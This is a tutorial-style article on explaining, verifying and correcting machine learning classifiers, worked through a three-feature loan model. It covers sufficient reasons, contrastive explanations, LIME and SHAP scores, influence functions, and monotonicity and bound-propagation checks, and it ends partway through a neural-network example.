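# Using explanations and verification queries to trust, reject or repair a machine learning model

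## What a user decides about a prediction and about a model

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. A developer collects past cases, each labelled with the right answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs mostly match the labels. A classifier is a common kind of model that assigns each input to one of a set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "grant" or "refuse" for a loan application. An instance is a single input, described by the values of its features, such as an applicant's income or absence of debts.

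No programmer wrote the rule that a machine learning model follows, and for many kinds of model, nobody can easily read it from the trained model. The field of explainable AI (XAI) builds tools for questioning these models. With an explanation query, a user asks why the model gave its prediction for one instance. With a verification query, a user asks whether the model has a stated property over all inputs or a defined region of them, for example that it never refuses an applicant with a high income and no debts. A bank employee might use these queries to decide whether to act on a prediction, and the bank might use them to decide whether to keep using the model.

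### A loan classifier with eight possible customers

Coste-Marquis and Marquis (2023), in *Rectifying Binary Classifiers*, ask how to modify a classifier when its treatment of an instance conflicts with expert knowledge. A small loan classifier from their work on this problem has three yes-or-no features:

- x1 = 1 if the customer has a low income, 0 if the income is high;
- x2 = 1 if the customer has repaid an earlier loan;
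- x3 = 1 if the customer has debts.

Three digits therefore describe a customer completely. The model grants a loan to people with a high income and no repaid loan, and to people with a low income and debts. In logical notation, it grants a loan exactly when (¬x1 ∧ ¬x2) ∨ (x1 ∧ x3), where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

Bob, customer 110, has a low income and no debts, and he has repaid an earlier loan. The model refuses him a loan. Alice, an experienced bank employee, disagrees. Her own two rules are that a customer with a low income and no debts should get the loan, and that a customer who has never repaid a loan should not.

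| Customer | Income | Repaid an earlier loan | Debts | Model | Alice's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | high | no | no | grant | refuse |
| 001 | high | no | yes | grant | refuse |
| 010 | high | yes | no | refuse | silent |
| 011 | high | yes | yes | refuse | silent |
| 100 | low | no | no | refuse | in conflict |
| 101 | low | no | yes | grant | refuse |
| 110 (Bob) | low | yes | no | refuse | grant |
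| 111 | low | yes | yes | grant | silent |

Alice's complaint extends beyond Bob. Her rules contradict the model on four of the eight customers and give no answer for three others. Both rules apply to customer 100, but they give opposite answers. Any procedure that changes the model to fit her rules must specify how to resolve such conflicts.

With three features, anyone can read the whole model from a table. Thirty yes-or-no features would give more than a billion possible customers, so people would have to rely on queries.

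### Accepting a prediction and keeping a model

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes two meanings of trust. Users trust a prediction when they are confident enough to act on it, and they trust a model when they expect it to behave reasonably once deployed.

The bank can accept the model's prediction for Bob and send him the refusal letter, or it can reject the prediction, which means withholding it and often passing the case to a person such as Alice. Neither choice changes the model, so the next customer with Bob's three features will get the same prediction.

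The bank can keep the model as a whole in service, withdraw it, or repair it by relearning or correcting. To relearn is to retrain all or part of the model on changed data or with a changed objective. To correct is to change the model directly so that it gives the required outputs, without ordinary retraining. An answer to a query can therefore lead to four actions: accept, reject, relearn and correct. Keeping or withdrawing a model amounts to accepting or rejecting all its predictions.

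A user's decision about a prediction can differ from their decision about the model, as an example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows. They trained a classifier on posts from old internet discussion groups to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on unseen messages. They then applied LIME, a tool from the same paper that produces a feature attribution. This gives each feature (here, each word) a score meant to show how much it contributed to the prediction. For the message they examined, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Such a word is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for the prediction. When the message headers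 were removed, the classifier relied on the names of prolific posters instead.

A moderator could sensibly accept most of this classifier's predictions on more messages from the same archive, but should not deploy it on messages from anywhere else. Test accuracy could not expose the problem because the test messages came from the same source and had the same accidental pattern. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and validation data. These examples were chosen to make a point, so they show that explanations can expose such a flaw, but not how often people would notice it.

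A model worth keeping in service will still get some cases wrong, and for those it may be enough to reject the prediction and leave the model unchanged. Changing the model to correct Bob's case may also change the predictions for customers nobody had considered, whereas rejecting his prediction would not.

### Who is in a position to decide

Few people can take all four actions. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) groups the people around a model by what they want to understand. A loan officer mainly wants the right answer for the case at hand. A loan applicant may care more about how the model decides, and especially where it errs, because they might appeal. Developers care most about the model's errors because they want to change its behaviour. Auditors want to know whether the behaviour and the errors comply with the law.

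In the loan example, Alice is both an end user and a domain expert. She can overrule the model's prediction about Bob, but in most organisations she could not change the model itself. Bob can only appeal. The developer can relearn or correct the model, but may know too little about lending to tell which of the eight predictions are wrong. An auditor may have no particular customer in mind and will mostly want verification queries.

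An automatic monitor can also make some of these decisions. It runs alongside the classifier and holds back predictions that fail a test, for example any loan approval for a customer who has never repaid a loan. Unlike Alice, it can check every case, but it applies only the tests that someone gave it.

A person who knows lending may not be able to change the model, and some tools aim to solve this problem. *PyXAI* (Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) describes a software library for users who know something about the domain but are not machine learning specialists. Such a user may know the right prediction for only a few instances, and the library lets them use that knowledge to change the model.

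### From query to repair: the PyXAI cycle

PyXAI grew out of earlier research that combined explanation with verification at CRIL, a computer science laboratory in Lens, France. In *On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations*, Audemard, Koriche and Marquis (2020) divided questions about a classifier into those that concern a given input and those that don't. They listed three explanation queries and eleven verification queries and tried them on a toy model that sorts fruit into grapefruits, bananas and apples by taste, colour and shape.

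One of their verification queries identifies the features a class requires. The toy model classifies only round things as apples, which is reassuring. Another query measures how far two classes overlap. Five combinations of features count as a banana, a grapefruit or both, and one of the five counts as both. No combination counts as both an apple and a grapefruit. By this measure bananas are closer to grapefruits than apples are, and Audemard, Koriche and Marquis note that a user could find this counter-intuitive and suspect a problem in the model. Marquis, Audemard and colleagues (2021), in *A Pinch of XAI from a KR Perspective*, define verification queries as determining how far the classes, as the classifier identifies them, comply with the user's expectations.

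PyXAI handles models built from decision trees, which make predictions through a series of yes-or-no tests. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues depict the use of PyXAI as a cycle, which Bob's case can follow.

1. The user gives the model an instance and receives a prediction. For 110 the loan classifier answers "refuse".
2. The user asks "Why?" The library can answer with a sufficient reason, a smallest set of the instance's feature values that alone forces the prediction. One such reason for Bob is "low income and no debts".
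3. The user may also ask "Why not?", meaning why the model did not give the answer that the user expected. The reply is a contrastive explanation, a smallest set of features whose values, if changed, could change the prediction. For Bob, the debts alone are enough: if he had some, the model would lend to him.
4. If the user finds the prediction wrong, or the explanation wrong, the user supplies a rule that contradicts it. The library then rectifies the model, changing it so that it obeys the rule and leaving its other predictions as they were.
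5. The rectified model takes the place of the old one, and the user can question it in turn.

A person may take the fourth step even if they agree with a prediction, because they object to the grounds for it. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants classify emails with the help of an AI system. According to their instructions, one group can turn on or off a feature that the system marked as present in an email and see whether the system's classification changes. They then give their own classification, and if they accept the system's answer but dispute the features it identified, they also adjust those features.

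The PyXAI cycle covers only part of the user's decision. It goes from disagreement straight to a corrected model, with no option to set aside a single prediction or relearn from better data, and it does not include verification queries. PyXAI also supports correction for fewer kinds of model than explanation. Its *Release Notes* list correction, from version 1.1.0, for single decision trees and random forests (sets of trees that vote), and only where there are two classes. *Talking Back* (2025) collects a wider range of responses from other systems. Some let the user rate an explanation, or edit it and hand it back, while others, whose models are readable sets of rules, let the user edit the rules.

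### Faithful explanations and correct predictions

A faithful explanation correctly describes what the model computes, whether or not the model is right. A counterexample can show that an explanation is unfaithful. Suppose a tool explained Bob's refusal by his low income alone. Customer 101 also has a low income, but the model grants that loan, so low income alone does not force a refusal. "Low income and no debts" passes the same check, because the model refuses both customers who fit it, 100 and 110.

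PyXAI's website uses "correct" as another word for faithful, so a "correct" explanation can belong to an incorrect prediction. Bob's explanation is "correct" in this sense because the model does turn away people with low incomes and no debts. But if Alice is right, the prediction is incorrect, because under her first rule the bank should lend to these people.

An unfaithful explanation can do more harm when it sounds sensible. For example, a tool might say that customer 111 gets a loan because they repaid an earlier one, and most bank employees would accept that. But the model refuses all three of the other customers who have repaid a loan. The combination of low income and debts is what guarantees 111 the loan, and an employee who saw that would start to question the model.

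Somebody can check whether an explanation is faithful to a model without knowing anything about lending, but whether the prediction is right depends on facts about lending. Chen and colleagues make this distinction precise with three functions. For an instance x, f(x) is the true answer, g(x) is the model's prediction, and z(x) is the model's error, which is 1 where the first two differ and 0 where they agree. In the loan example, g is the "Model" column of the table. The table has no column for f, and Alice's rules are partial and possibly mistaken evidence about it.

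Explanation methods mostly derive their output from g. Chen and colleagues show theoretically that such explanations can improve a person's understanding of g, but not of f or z without some assumption about what the person already knows about the task. One reason is that g(x) is assumed to be the best prediction the model can give, so the model contains no further information about the truth that an explanation could reveal. Someone who knows nothing about credit learns from Bob's explanation how the model treats people like Bob, but cannot conclude from it that the refusal is a mistake. Alice can draw that conclusion because she has a rule of her own.

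Chen and colleagues also ran experiments in which they varied how far participants' intuitions applied by controlling what participants saw. Participants without usable intuitions agreed with the model's predictions more often. Participants also agreed more often when the explanation matched their intuitions. The researchers say these results support their theory but do not directly establish its theorems. The second result is also a reason for caution, because the false story about customer 111 matches intuition too.

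Outside knowledge can be wrong, and methods differ in how much priority they give it. *Rectifying Classifiers* (Marquis, 2022) assumes an expert who is more reliable than the model but whose knowledge is typically incomplete, which fits the three rows that Alice's rules don't cover. *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* (2024) does not give the user's feedback automatic priority and studies alternatives for different situations. The choice matters for Bob's bank because, if Alice's second rule is bad lending policy, a model that follows it will refuse 000, 001 and 101 for a bad reason, and a perfectly faithful explanation of each refusal will cite her rule.

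## Explanation queries about a single prediction

When Alice asks why the model refused Bob, the answer depends on the kind of explanation she requests. She can get a rule that the refusal follows, a change that would reverse it, a score for each of Bob's features, or a list of the past cases that shaped the prediction. These explanations all describe the same model, but they can lead her to different decisions.

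### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason forces the prediction with a smallest set of feature values. To make this exact, let x be the instance, z any possible input and g(x), as before, the model's prediction for x. A set S of features gives a sufficient reason if it meets two conditions:

- every z that agrees with x on all features in S gets the same prediction, g(z) = g(x);
- no smaller set contained in S has this property.

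"Smallest" therefore means that every feature in the set is needed, not that the set has the fewest features possible, so one prediction can have both a short sufficient reason and a long one. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) prove in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* that every decision has at least one sufficient reason, and they note that some decisions have very many.

Audemard and colleagues describe a greedy algorithm that finds one sufficient reason in their work on tractable queries. It starts with all the instance's values and removes them one at a time, restoring a value if the remaining ones no longer force the prediction. For Bob, who has a low income, a repaid loan and no debts, it could run as follows.

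1. Drop the low income. The remaining values fit customers 010 and 110. The model refuses both, so income stays out.
2. Drop the repaid loan. Only "no debts" remains, which also fits customer 000, and the model grants that loan. The algorithm restores the repaid loan.
3. Drop the absence of debts. Only "repaid loan" remains, which also fits customer 111, and the model grants that loan too. The algorithm restores the absence of debts.

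The result is "a repaid loan and no debts". If the algorithm had started by dropping the repaid loan, it would have ended with "low income and no debts". These are the only two sufficient reasons for Bob's refusal. One pass is enough, because a value that the algorithm had to restore remains necessary as it drops other values.

With eight customers, anyone can do the test by reading the table. For a larger model, a logic solver searches for an input that keeps the remaining values but gets a different prediction. If no such input exists, those values force the prediction. The search time depends on the kind of model.

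Reading a path through a decision tree can miss some reasons for a prediction, although it looks like an easier way to find one. Suppose the developer draws the loan classifier as a tree that tests income first, then checks low-income customers for debts and high-income customers for a repaid loan. Bob's path is "low income, no debts". In a 2026 talk on PyXAI, Audemard and colleagues call such a path the direct reason. The path doesn't show Alice that a repaid loan and no debts would also force a refusal.

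Specialists can make this mistake too. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) use a textbook decision tree in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* to predict whether a user will read or skip an item. The tree predicts "reads" for a short item in a new thread by a known author. They conclude from inspecting the tree that "short and new thread" is the only sufficient reason for this prediction, but under their own logical encoding of the tree, "short and known author" also forces it.

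Direct reasons can also include unnecessary feature values. In an example from the PyXAI talk, three trees vote on an instance with four features. The direct reason combines the paths through all three trees and contains all four feature values, although two of them are sufficient for the prediction.

Darwiche and Hirth combine all of a decision's sufficient reasons into its complete reason. For Bob, this is "no debts, and either a low income or a repaid loan". They call a value necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason, and prove that changing one necessary value while keeping everything else fixed always reverses the decision. Bob's only necessary value is the absence of debts.

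Sufficient reasons also give exact meanings to "because" and "even if". A decision is made "because" of some values only if those values are its only sufficient reason. Bob's refusal has more than one, so "because" doesn't apply to it, but "even if" does. The model would refuse Bob even if he had never repaid a loan, because he has a low income and no debts. Without the repaid loan he would be customer 100, whose refusal has only that sufficient reason.

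A sufficient reason can show that a model is flawed even when its prediction is acceptable. In an example from Darwiche and Hirth, Susan is a college applicant who passed the entrance exam, has high grades and comes from a rich hometown. "Passed the exam and has high grades" is sufficient for her admission, but so is "passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown". Susan would still be admitted if her hometown were different. However, hometown appears in a minimal sufficient set only if it changes the decision for some applicant. The classifier must therefore reject at least one applicant who passed the exam and whom it would admit with a different hometown. A college could sensibly accept the prediction for Susan and still decide to repair the model.

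### Contrastive explanations and hitting sets

Alice expected the model to grant the loan, so she may prefer to ask why it did not. In the notation above, a contrastive explanation is a set of features Y such that some input z agrees with x on every feature outside Y and has g(z) ≠ g(x), and no proper subset of Y has this property.

Besides {debts}, Bob has a second contrastive explanation, {income, repaid loan}. Changing both his income and his repayment history turns him into customer 000, who gets a loan. The model still refuses him if only his income changes (010) or only his repayment history changes (100).

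The definition requires only that some input z gets a different prediction, which matters for features with more than two values. If the bank recorded debts as an amount of money, {debts} would mean that some amount reverses the refusal, though other amounts might not.

Ignatiev and colleagues derive both sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations from one contradiction. The model denies Bob a loan, so his three feature values contradict the statement that it grants him one. A sufficient reason is a smallest group of those values that still contradicts the statement, and a contrastive explanation is a smallest group whose removal ends the contradiction. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) points out that better general algorithms for analysing contradictory formulas can also produce better explanations.

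Using the same view, Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons, and vice versa. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any element means it is no longer a hitting set.

| Features in Bob's sufficient reasons | Bob's contrastive explanations |
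|---|---|
| {income, debts} | {debts} |
| {repaid loan, debts} | {income, repaid loan} |

Debts occur in both sets on the left, so {debts} hits both. A hitting set without debts must contain income to hit one and the repaid loan to hit the other. The relationship also works from right to left, since a set that hits both contrastive explanations must contain debts and either income or the repaid loan. It holds because any sufficient reason left intact still guarantees the refusal, so a change must break every sufficient reason to reverse the decision.

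*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) traces this result to earlier work on diagnosing faulty systems and describes it as instrumental in listing all explanations of a prediction. The result also helps with questions of bias. In an example from *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020), the decision about an applicant called Scott has four sufficient reasons. Each contains a protected feature, which is a feature that should not affect the decision. The protected features therefore form a hitting set, and changing them alone could reverse Scott's result. If income were a protected feature at Bob's bank, his refusal would pass this test for bias, because "a repaid loan and no debts" does not include income.

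These answers give Alice specific grounds to dispute the policy behind the refusal as well as the refusal itself. The answer {debts} means that the bank would lend to Bob if he owed money elsewhere, which is hard to defend as lending policy. The sufficient reason "low income and no debts" has the same conditions as her first rule but the opposite outcome. The sufficient reason "a repaid loan and no debts" doesn't directly contradict either of her rules, but it treats a repaid loan as part of the reason to refuse, whereas her second rule refuses people who lack one.

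Bob would be unwise to treat the explanation as advice. *Recourse* is the usual term for telling people what they could change to get a better decision. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* discusses loan applicants who change their features enough to get approved without becoming more creditworthy. If they then default, both they and the lender are worse off. If Bob borrowed elsewhere to satisfy the model, he too would be changing his features without becoming more creditworthy.

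### Closest cases, fewest features and user preferences

Audemard and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as an instance of the class the user expected that differs from the original in as few features as possible. For Bob this is customer 111, who differs only in having debts. Customer 000 differs in two features, so {income, repaid loan} is a contrastive explanation that does not correspond to a counterfactual one. Several counterfactuals can tie. In their toy fruit model, an item that is not sweet, green or round counts as a grapefruit, and the nearest apples are two changes away, one green and round and the other sweet and round.

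The number of changes also measures robustness, which is the distance to the nearest instance with a different prediction. Bob's refusal has a robustness of 1, the lowest possible, so a single error in his file could have caused it. Alice might first check whether he really has no debts.

A user can also ask for the causes of both outcomes. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) defines questions of the form "Why P but not Q?", whose answers compare the causes of P with those of Q. Alice could similarly compare Bob's "low income and no debts" with the only sufficient reason for granting 111 a loan, "low income and debts", and see that they differ only in the debts.

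Minimum-cardinality explanations resemble sufficient reasons but have a different meaning. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) introduces them using medical tests, where each explanation is a smallest set of positive results that is enough for the classifier's decision. The method keeps the fewest 1s in the instance that preserve the prediction when the other 1s are changed to 0. Bob has two such explanations, "low income" and "repaid loan", because the model refuses both 100 and 010.

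Unlike sufficient reasons, these explanations hold only when every other feature is 0, so they depend on how the developer coded the features. If x1 had stood for a high income, Bob's x1 would have been 0, and the model would have refused him even with all his features at 0, so his minimum-cardinality explanation would have been empty. Treating 0 as the default makes sense for medical tests, where 0 means "nothing found", but income has no such natural zero.

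When a prediction has many explanations, the user's preferences can narrow them down. Audemard and colleagues write that their PyXAI library lets users discard explanations with features they do not understand, and contrastive explanations with features that nobody can change. Users can give features a utility or a cost. The library also accepts facts about how features are connected, for example that everyone over 21 is also over 18, and uses them to avoid suggesting impossible changes.

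Preferences can hide an explanation that Alice needs, even though they do not make any explanation less faithful. Bob cannot undo a loan he has already repaid, so a filter that keeps only changes he can make would remove {income, repaid loan} and leave only the suggestion to take on debts. Alice needs to see every explanation of Bob's prediction, including those that are useless to him.

### How LIME and SHAP score features

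LIME, the tool that exposed the irrelevant words in the religion classifier, scores features by imitating the model near one instance. It creates altered copies of the instance, records the model's prediction for each, and gives more weight to the closer copies. It then fits a simple model h, usually a linear one, by minimising

Σ π(z) · (g(z) − h(z))² + Ω(h),

where the sum runs over the altered copies z, π(z) is the weight of a copy, and Ω(h) is a penalty for using a complicated h. The coefficients of h are the scores.

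Bob's case is small enough to use all eight customers and drop the penalty. "Grant" counts as 1 and "refuse" as 0, and a customer's weight is halved for each feature that differs from Bob's. Each coefficient then equals the weighted share of customers granted a loan among those who match Bob on that feature, minus the share among those who do not. The share is 1/9 for customers without debts and 7/9 for those with debts, so the coefficient for having no debts is −2/3. The coefficient for a repaid loan is −1/3. The coefficient for low income is 0, because the share is 1/3 in both groups.

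The fitted model starts at 1 and subtracts 2/3 if a customer has no debts and 1/3 if they have repaid a loan. It gives Bob 0, which matches his refusal. But it gives customer 000 a score of 1/3, although the model being explained grants that loan, and customer 011 a score of 2/3, although that model refuses the loan. The amounts subtracted also depend on the customers' weights. If all eight customers had the same weight, having no debts and having repaid a loan would each subtract 1/2, so debts would no longer look more important.

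SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Let v(S) be the model's average output over customers who share Bob's values on the features in S. With n features in total, feature i gets the score

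φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. This is the same as revealing Bob's features one by one in every possible order and averaging how much the expected output moves when feature i appears.

If all eight customers are equally common, the average output is 1/2. It stays at 1/2 once Bob's low income is known, and falls to 1/4 if only his repaid loan or only his absence of debts is known. Low income and a repaid loan together leave it at 1/2. Any set that contains a sufficient reason brings it to 0. The six orders then give these changes:

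| Order of revealing features | Income | Repaid loan | Debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, repaid loan, debts | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| income, debts, repaid loan | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| repaid loan, income, debts | +1/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| repaid loan, debts, income | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| debts, income, repaid loan | −1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |
| debts, repaid loan, income | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| **Average (SHAP score)** | **0** | **−1/8** | **−3/8** |

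The scores add up to −1/2, the difference between Bob's output (a refusal) and the average output. SHAP guarantees that the scores add up to this difference for every instance, but a feature with a score of 0 can still be relevant. Income scores 0 because it helps Bob in one order and hurts him in another, and the two effects cancel. If Alice saw only the scores from LIME or SHAP, she could conclude that income played no part and miss "low income and no debts", the sufficient reason that contradicts her first rule.

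SHAP scores also depend on the population used for the averages. If the bank computed them only over customers without debts, learning that Bob has none would change nothing, so debts would score 0. Income and the repaid loan would score −1/8 each. Debts would go from the most important feature to the least important, even though the model and the customer are the same.

Attributions still have some connection to the logical explanations. In their experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues found a strong correlation between contrastive explanations and SHAP's output. In Bob's case, debts get the largest score and are also the only feature that can reverse the refusal by itself. Darwiche and Hirth note that LIME's output can approximate a sufficient reason, though it may leave out necessary values or include unnecessary ones.

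### Training examples behind a prediction

The cause of a bad prediction may lie in the training data rather than in the customer's features. An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how a prediction would change if the developer gave one training example slightly more weight or left it out. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought this technique from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017.

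Suppose that training chooses parameters θ to minimise the average loss L, a measure of error, over n examples. For a training example t and a test case x with the answer the user wants, the influence is

I(t, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(t).

Here ∇L is the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to small changes in the parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive influence means extra weight on t makes the model do worse on x. Removing t changes the loss on x by about −I(t, x)/n.

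The loan classifier is a logical formula with no adjustable parameters, so this calculation uses a hypothetical model that gives customers like Bob a single score θ. It is trained on five past customers with his profile, four whom the bank refused (label 0) and one to whom it lent (label 1). With a loss of ½(label − θ)², training sets θ to the average label, 0.2, and H is 1. Alice wants the answer 1 for Bob, so the gradient for his case is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Each past refusal has a gradient of 0.2 and therefore an influence of 0.8 × 0.2 = +0.16. The past loan has a gradient of −0.8 and therefore an influence of 0.8 × (−0.8) = −0.64.

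By this estimate, removing one refusal would reduce the loss on Bob's case by 0.032. Retraining on the other four cases would reduce it by about 0.039, so the estimate is fairly close. The estimate is less reliable for large neural networks, because the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is smooth around it.

Alice and the developer should check the four refusals first. Their influence does not show that the labels are wrong, because the bank may have had good reasons to refuse those people, perhaps ones its data do not record. But if the files contain mistakes, the developer knows which examples to fix before relearning the model.

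### Which decisions each answer can justify

| Answer | What it guarantees | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | Every instance with these values gets the same prediction | Accepting the prediction if the user endorses the rule, otherwise rejecting it or correcting the model |
| Contrastive explanation | Some change to these features alone gives a different prediction | Rejecting the prediction or questioning the model if the change should not matter |
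| Counterfactual explanation | No instance of the expected class is closer | The same, and checking the input when very few features differ |
| Minimum-cardinality explanation | The prediction stays the same with all other features at 0 | Little, unless 0 is a natural starting point |
| LIME score | Best fit of a simple model to the chosen samples and weights | Deciding what to investigate next |
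| SHAP score | Scores add up to the difference from the chosen average | Deciding what to investigate next |
| Influence function | An estimate of how one training example affects the loss | Checking training data before relearning |

Alice still needs her own knowledge of lending to judge whether the prediction is right, whatever guarantee the explanation has. If she wants to change the model rather than just reject one prediction, sufficient reasons are more useful than scores because they show exactly whom they cover. "A repaid loan and no debts" covers Bob and customer 010. If Alice replaced it with a rule that such people should get loans, the bank would also start lending to 010, whom her present rules don't cover. She can't work out who else a change would affect from a SHAP score of −3/8 for debts.

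## Verification queries about the whole model

A verification query checks whether the model meets an expectation, such as "we lend to people who earn well and owe nothing". Its answer also covers customers nobody has looked at yet, whereas every explanation of why Bob was refused a loan starts from his case.

### From an expectation to a property

Checking an expectation requires stating which inputs it covers and what the model must do with them. Here the inputs are all customers with x1 = 0 (a high income) and x3 = 0 (no debts), and the model must grant each of them a loan. A solver then searches for a counterexample, which is a customer who fits this description but whom the model refuses. If a complete search found none, that would prove the model meets the expectation. The solver finds customer 010, who has also repaid an earlier loan, so the model does not meet it.

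Other expectations involve two customers. "Clearing your debts should never lead to a loan being refused" is about a customer with debts and the same customer without them, so the solver has to search for a pair.

In their work on tractable queries, Audemard and colleagues first replace the classifier with a Boolean circuit, which is a logical description that gives the same output as the classifier for every input. They then put their queries to the circuit, and the answers again come faster for some kinds of model than for others. The loan classifier needs no translation, because it is already a formula, φ for short:

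φ = (¬x1 ∧ ¬x2) ∨ (x1 ∧ x3).

### Counts, frequencies and prototypes

The simplest queries count or list the inputs that the model assigns to a class. The loan classifier grants a loan to four of the eight possible customers: 000, 001, 101 and 111. On seeing the list, Alice would object to 101, because this customer has a low income, debts and no repaid loan. If the list is too long to read, the count still shows whether the model lends to far more kinds of people than the bank intended.

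A model with several classes can also give more than one answer, or none. The toy fruit model assigns a fruit to every class that gets votes from at least two of its three trees. A sweet, green, round fruit gets one vote for each class, so the model gives no answer. The only fruit it classifies as both a grapefruit and a banana has none of these features. Audemard and colleagues count and list such inputs because a user can't base a decision on an ambiguous or missing answer.

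The loan classifier always gives exactly one of two answers, so both counts are zero. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) leaves out these queries for two-class models, where they become trivial or reduce to other queries. The bank could still run them on Alice's rules to find the customers for whom the rules give no answer or conflicting answers.

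Another query measures how often a feature occurs in a class. Let Σ be the circuit, y the class and x_k the feature. Writing Σ | t for the circuit with t fixed as true, and ‖·‖ for the number of assignments that satisfy a formula, the frequency of x_k in y is

‖Σ | (y ∧ x_k)‖ / ‖Σ | y‖.

Among the four customers who get a loan, the frequency of debts is 3/4, because the numerator includes only 001, 101 and 111.

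| Feature | Frequency among "grant" | Frequency among "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Repaid an earlier loan | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Debts | 3/4 | 1/4 |

These figures would worry a bank, since debts are common among the people it would lend to and repaid loans are common among the people it would turn away. But the figures are counts of possible customers, not actual applicants. If hardly anyone with debts applies, most actual borrowers could still be free of debt.

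A feature with frequency 1 is mandatory for the class, and a feature with frequency 0 is forbidden. A solver can test whether a feature is mandatory by searching for one member of the class without it, so no counting is needed. No feature is mandatory or forbidden for getting a loan in general. But if the bank restricts the query to people with low incomes, debts become mandatory, because the model lends to only two of the four such customers, 101 and 111.

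A feature is irrelevant to a class if switching its value never changes whether an instance belongs to the class. Income is relevant because customer 000 gets a loan and customer 100, who differs only in income, does not, even though income has the same frequency in the "grant" and "refuse" classes. Repaid loans and debts are relevant too. If a bank believes that a feature such as nationality should play no part in lending, this query checks whether it affects the model's decision for any customer.

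The user may also have a typical member of the class in mind. Audemard and colleagues define the distance between a class and such a prototype as the largest number of features in which any member of the class differs from it. Their prototype of an apple is sweet, round and not green. The model also accepts a round, green apple that is not sweet, so the distance is 2. The bank's prototype of a good borrower might be 010, with a high income, a repaid loan and no debts. Customer 101 differs from this prototype in every feature and still gets a loan, so the distance is 3, the largest possible. The model also refuses the prototype a loan, which the distance alone would not show.

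### Checking the direction of a feature's effect

A classifier is monotone for a class in a feature if switching the feature from 0 to 1 never removes an instance from the class. It is anti-monotone if switching the feature from 1 to 0 never does so. Audemard and colleagues turn both into a test of logical entailment. Write φ | x3 for the formula φ with debts set to 1, φ | ¬x3 for φ with debts set to 0, and ⊨ for "entails", meaning that every customer who satisfies the left side also satisfies the right. Then

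- the model is monotone in debts if φ ⊨ φ | x3;
- the model is anti-monotone in debts if φ ⊨ φ | ¬x3.

Setting debts to 1 turns φ into (¬x1 ∧ ¬x2) ∨ x1. Every customer who satisfies φ also satisfies this formula, so no customer loses the loan by taking on debts. Setting debts to 0 leaves only ¬x1 ∧ ¬x2. Customers 101 and 111 satisfy φ but not this second formula, so they would lose the loan by clearing their debts, whereas the bank would expect customers to lose it by taking on debts.

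The same test gives equally odd results for the other two features.

| Change to a customer | What a bank would expect | What the loan classifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Clears debts | Never loses the loan | Can lose it (101 → 100, 111 → 110) |
| Takes on debts | May lose the loan | Never loses it |
| Gets a higher income | Never loses the loan | Can lose it (111 → 011) |
| Repays an earlier loan | Never loses the loan | Can lose it (000 → 010, 001 → 011) |

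These counterexamples show that the model is faulty, but they don't show which predictions are wrong. The model grants 101 a loan and refuses 100, so at least one of these predictions conflicts with the bank's expectation. Alice's second rule would resolve this conflict by refusing 101. Her first rule would resolve the conflict between 111 and 110 by lending to 110, who is Bob. An employee who reviews applications one at a time might never notice such conflicts, because each prediction can look acceptable on its own.

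Regulation imposes monotonicity constraints in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026). *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) defines the property for numerical scores. If a contains the values of the features that should raise the score and b contains the values of all the others, the model f must satisfy f(a, b) ≤ f(a′, b) for every b whenever each value in a′ is at least as high as its counterpart in a.

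### Bounding a small neural network by hand

Many credit scores come from neural networks. A network computes its output with simple units called neurons, each of which adds up weighted inputs and a constant. In many networks, the neuron then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative sums with 0 and leaves other values alone. Most verification queries about a network f have the form

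for every x in the region X, f(x) satisfies the condition P.

A common example is local robustness. X contains all inputs within a small distance of a given input, and P requires the network to put them all in the same class.

Suppose that a bank scores customers by income a and debts b, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The network has two neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(a − b)
- h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The bank lends if the score s = h1 − h2 is above 0. It wants to know whether everyone with an income of at least 0.6 and debts of at most 0.4 gets a loan.

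Bound propagation pushes the possible range of values through the network one layer at a time.

1. The inputs lie in the ranges 0.6 to 1 for a and 0 to 0.4 for b.
2. Therefore a − b lies between 0.2 and 1, and a + b − 1 lies between −0.4 and 0.4.
3. After ReLU, h1 lies between 0.2 and 1, and h2 between 0 and 0.4.
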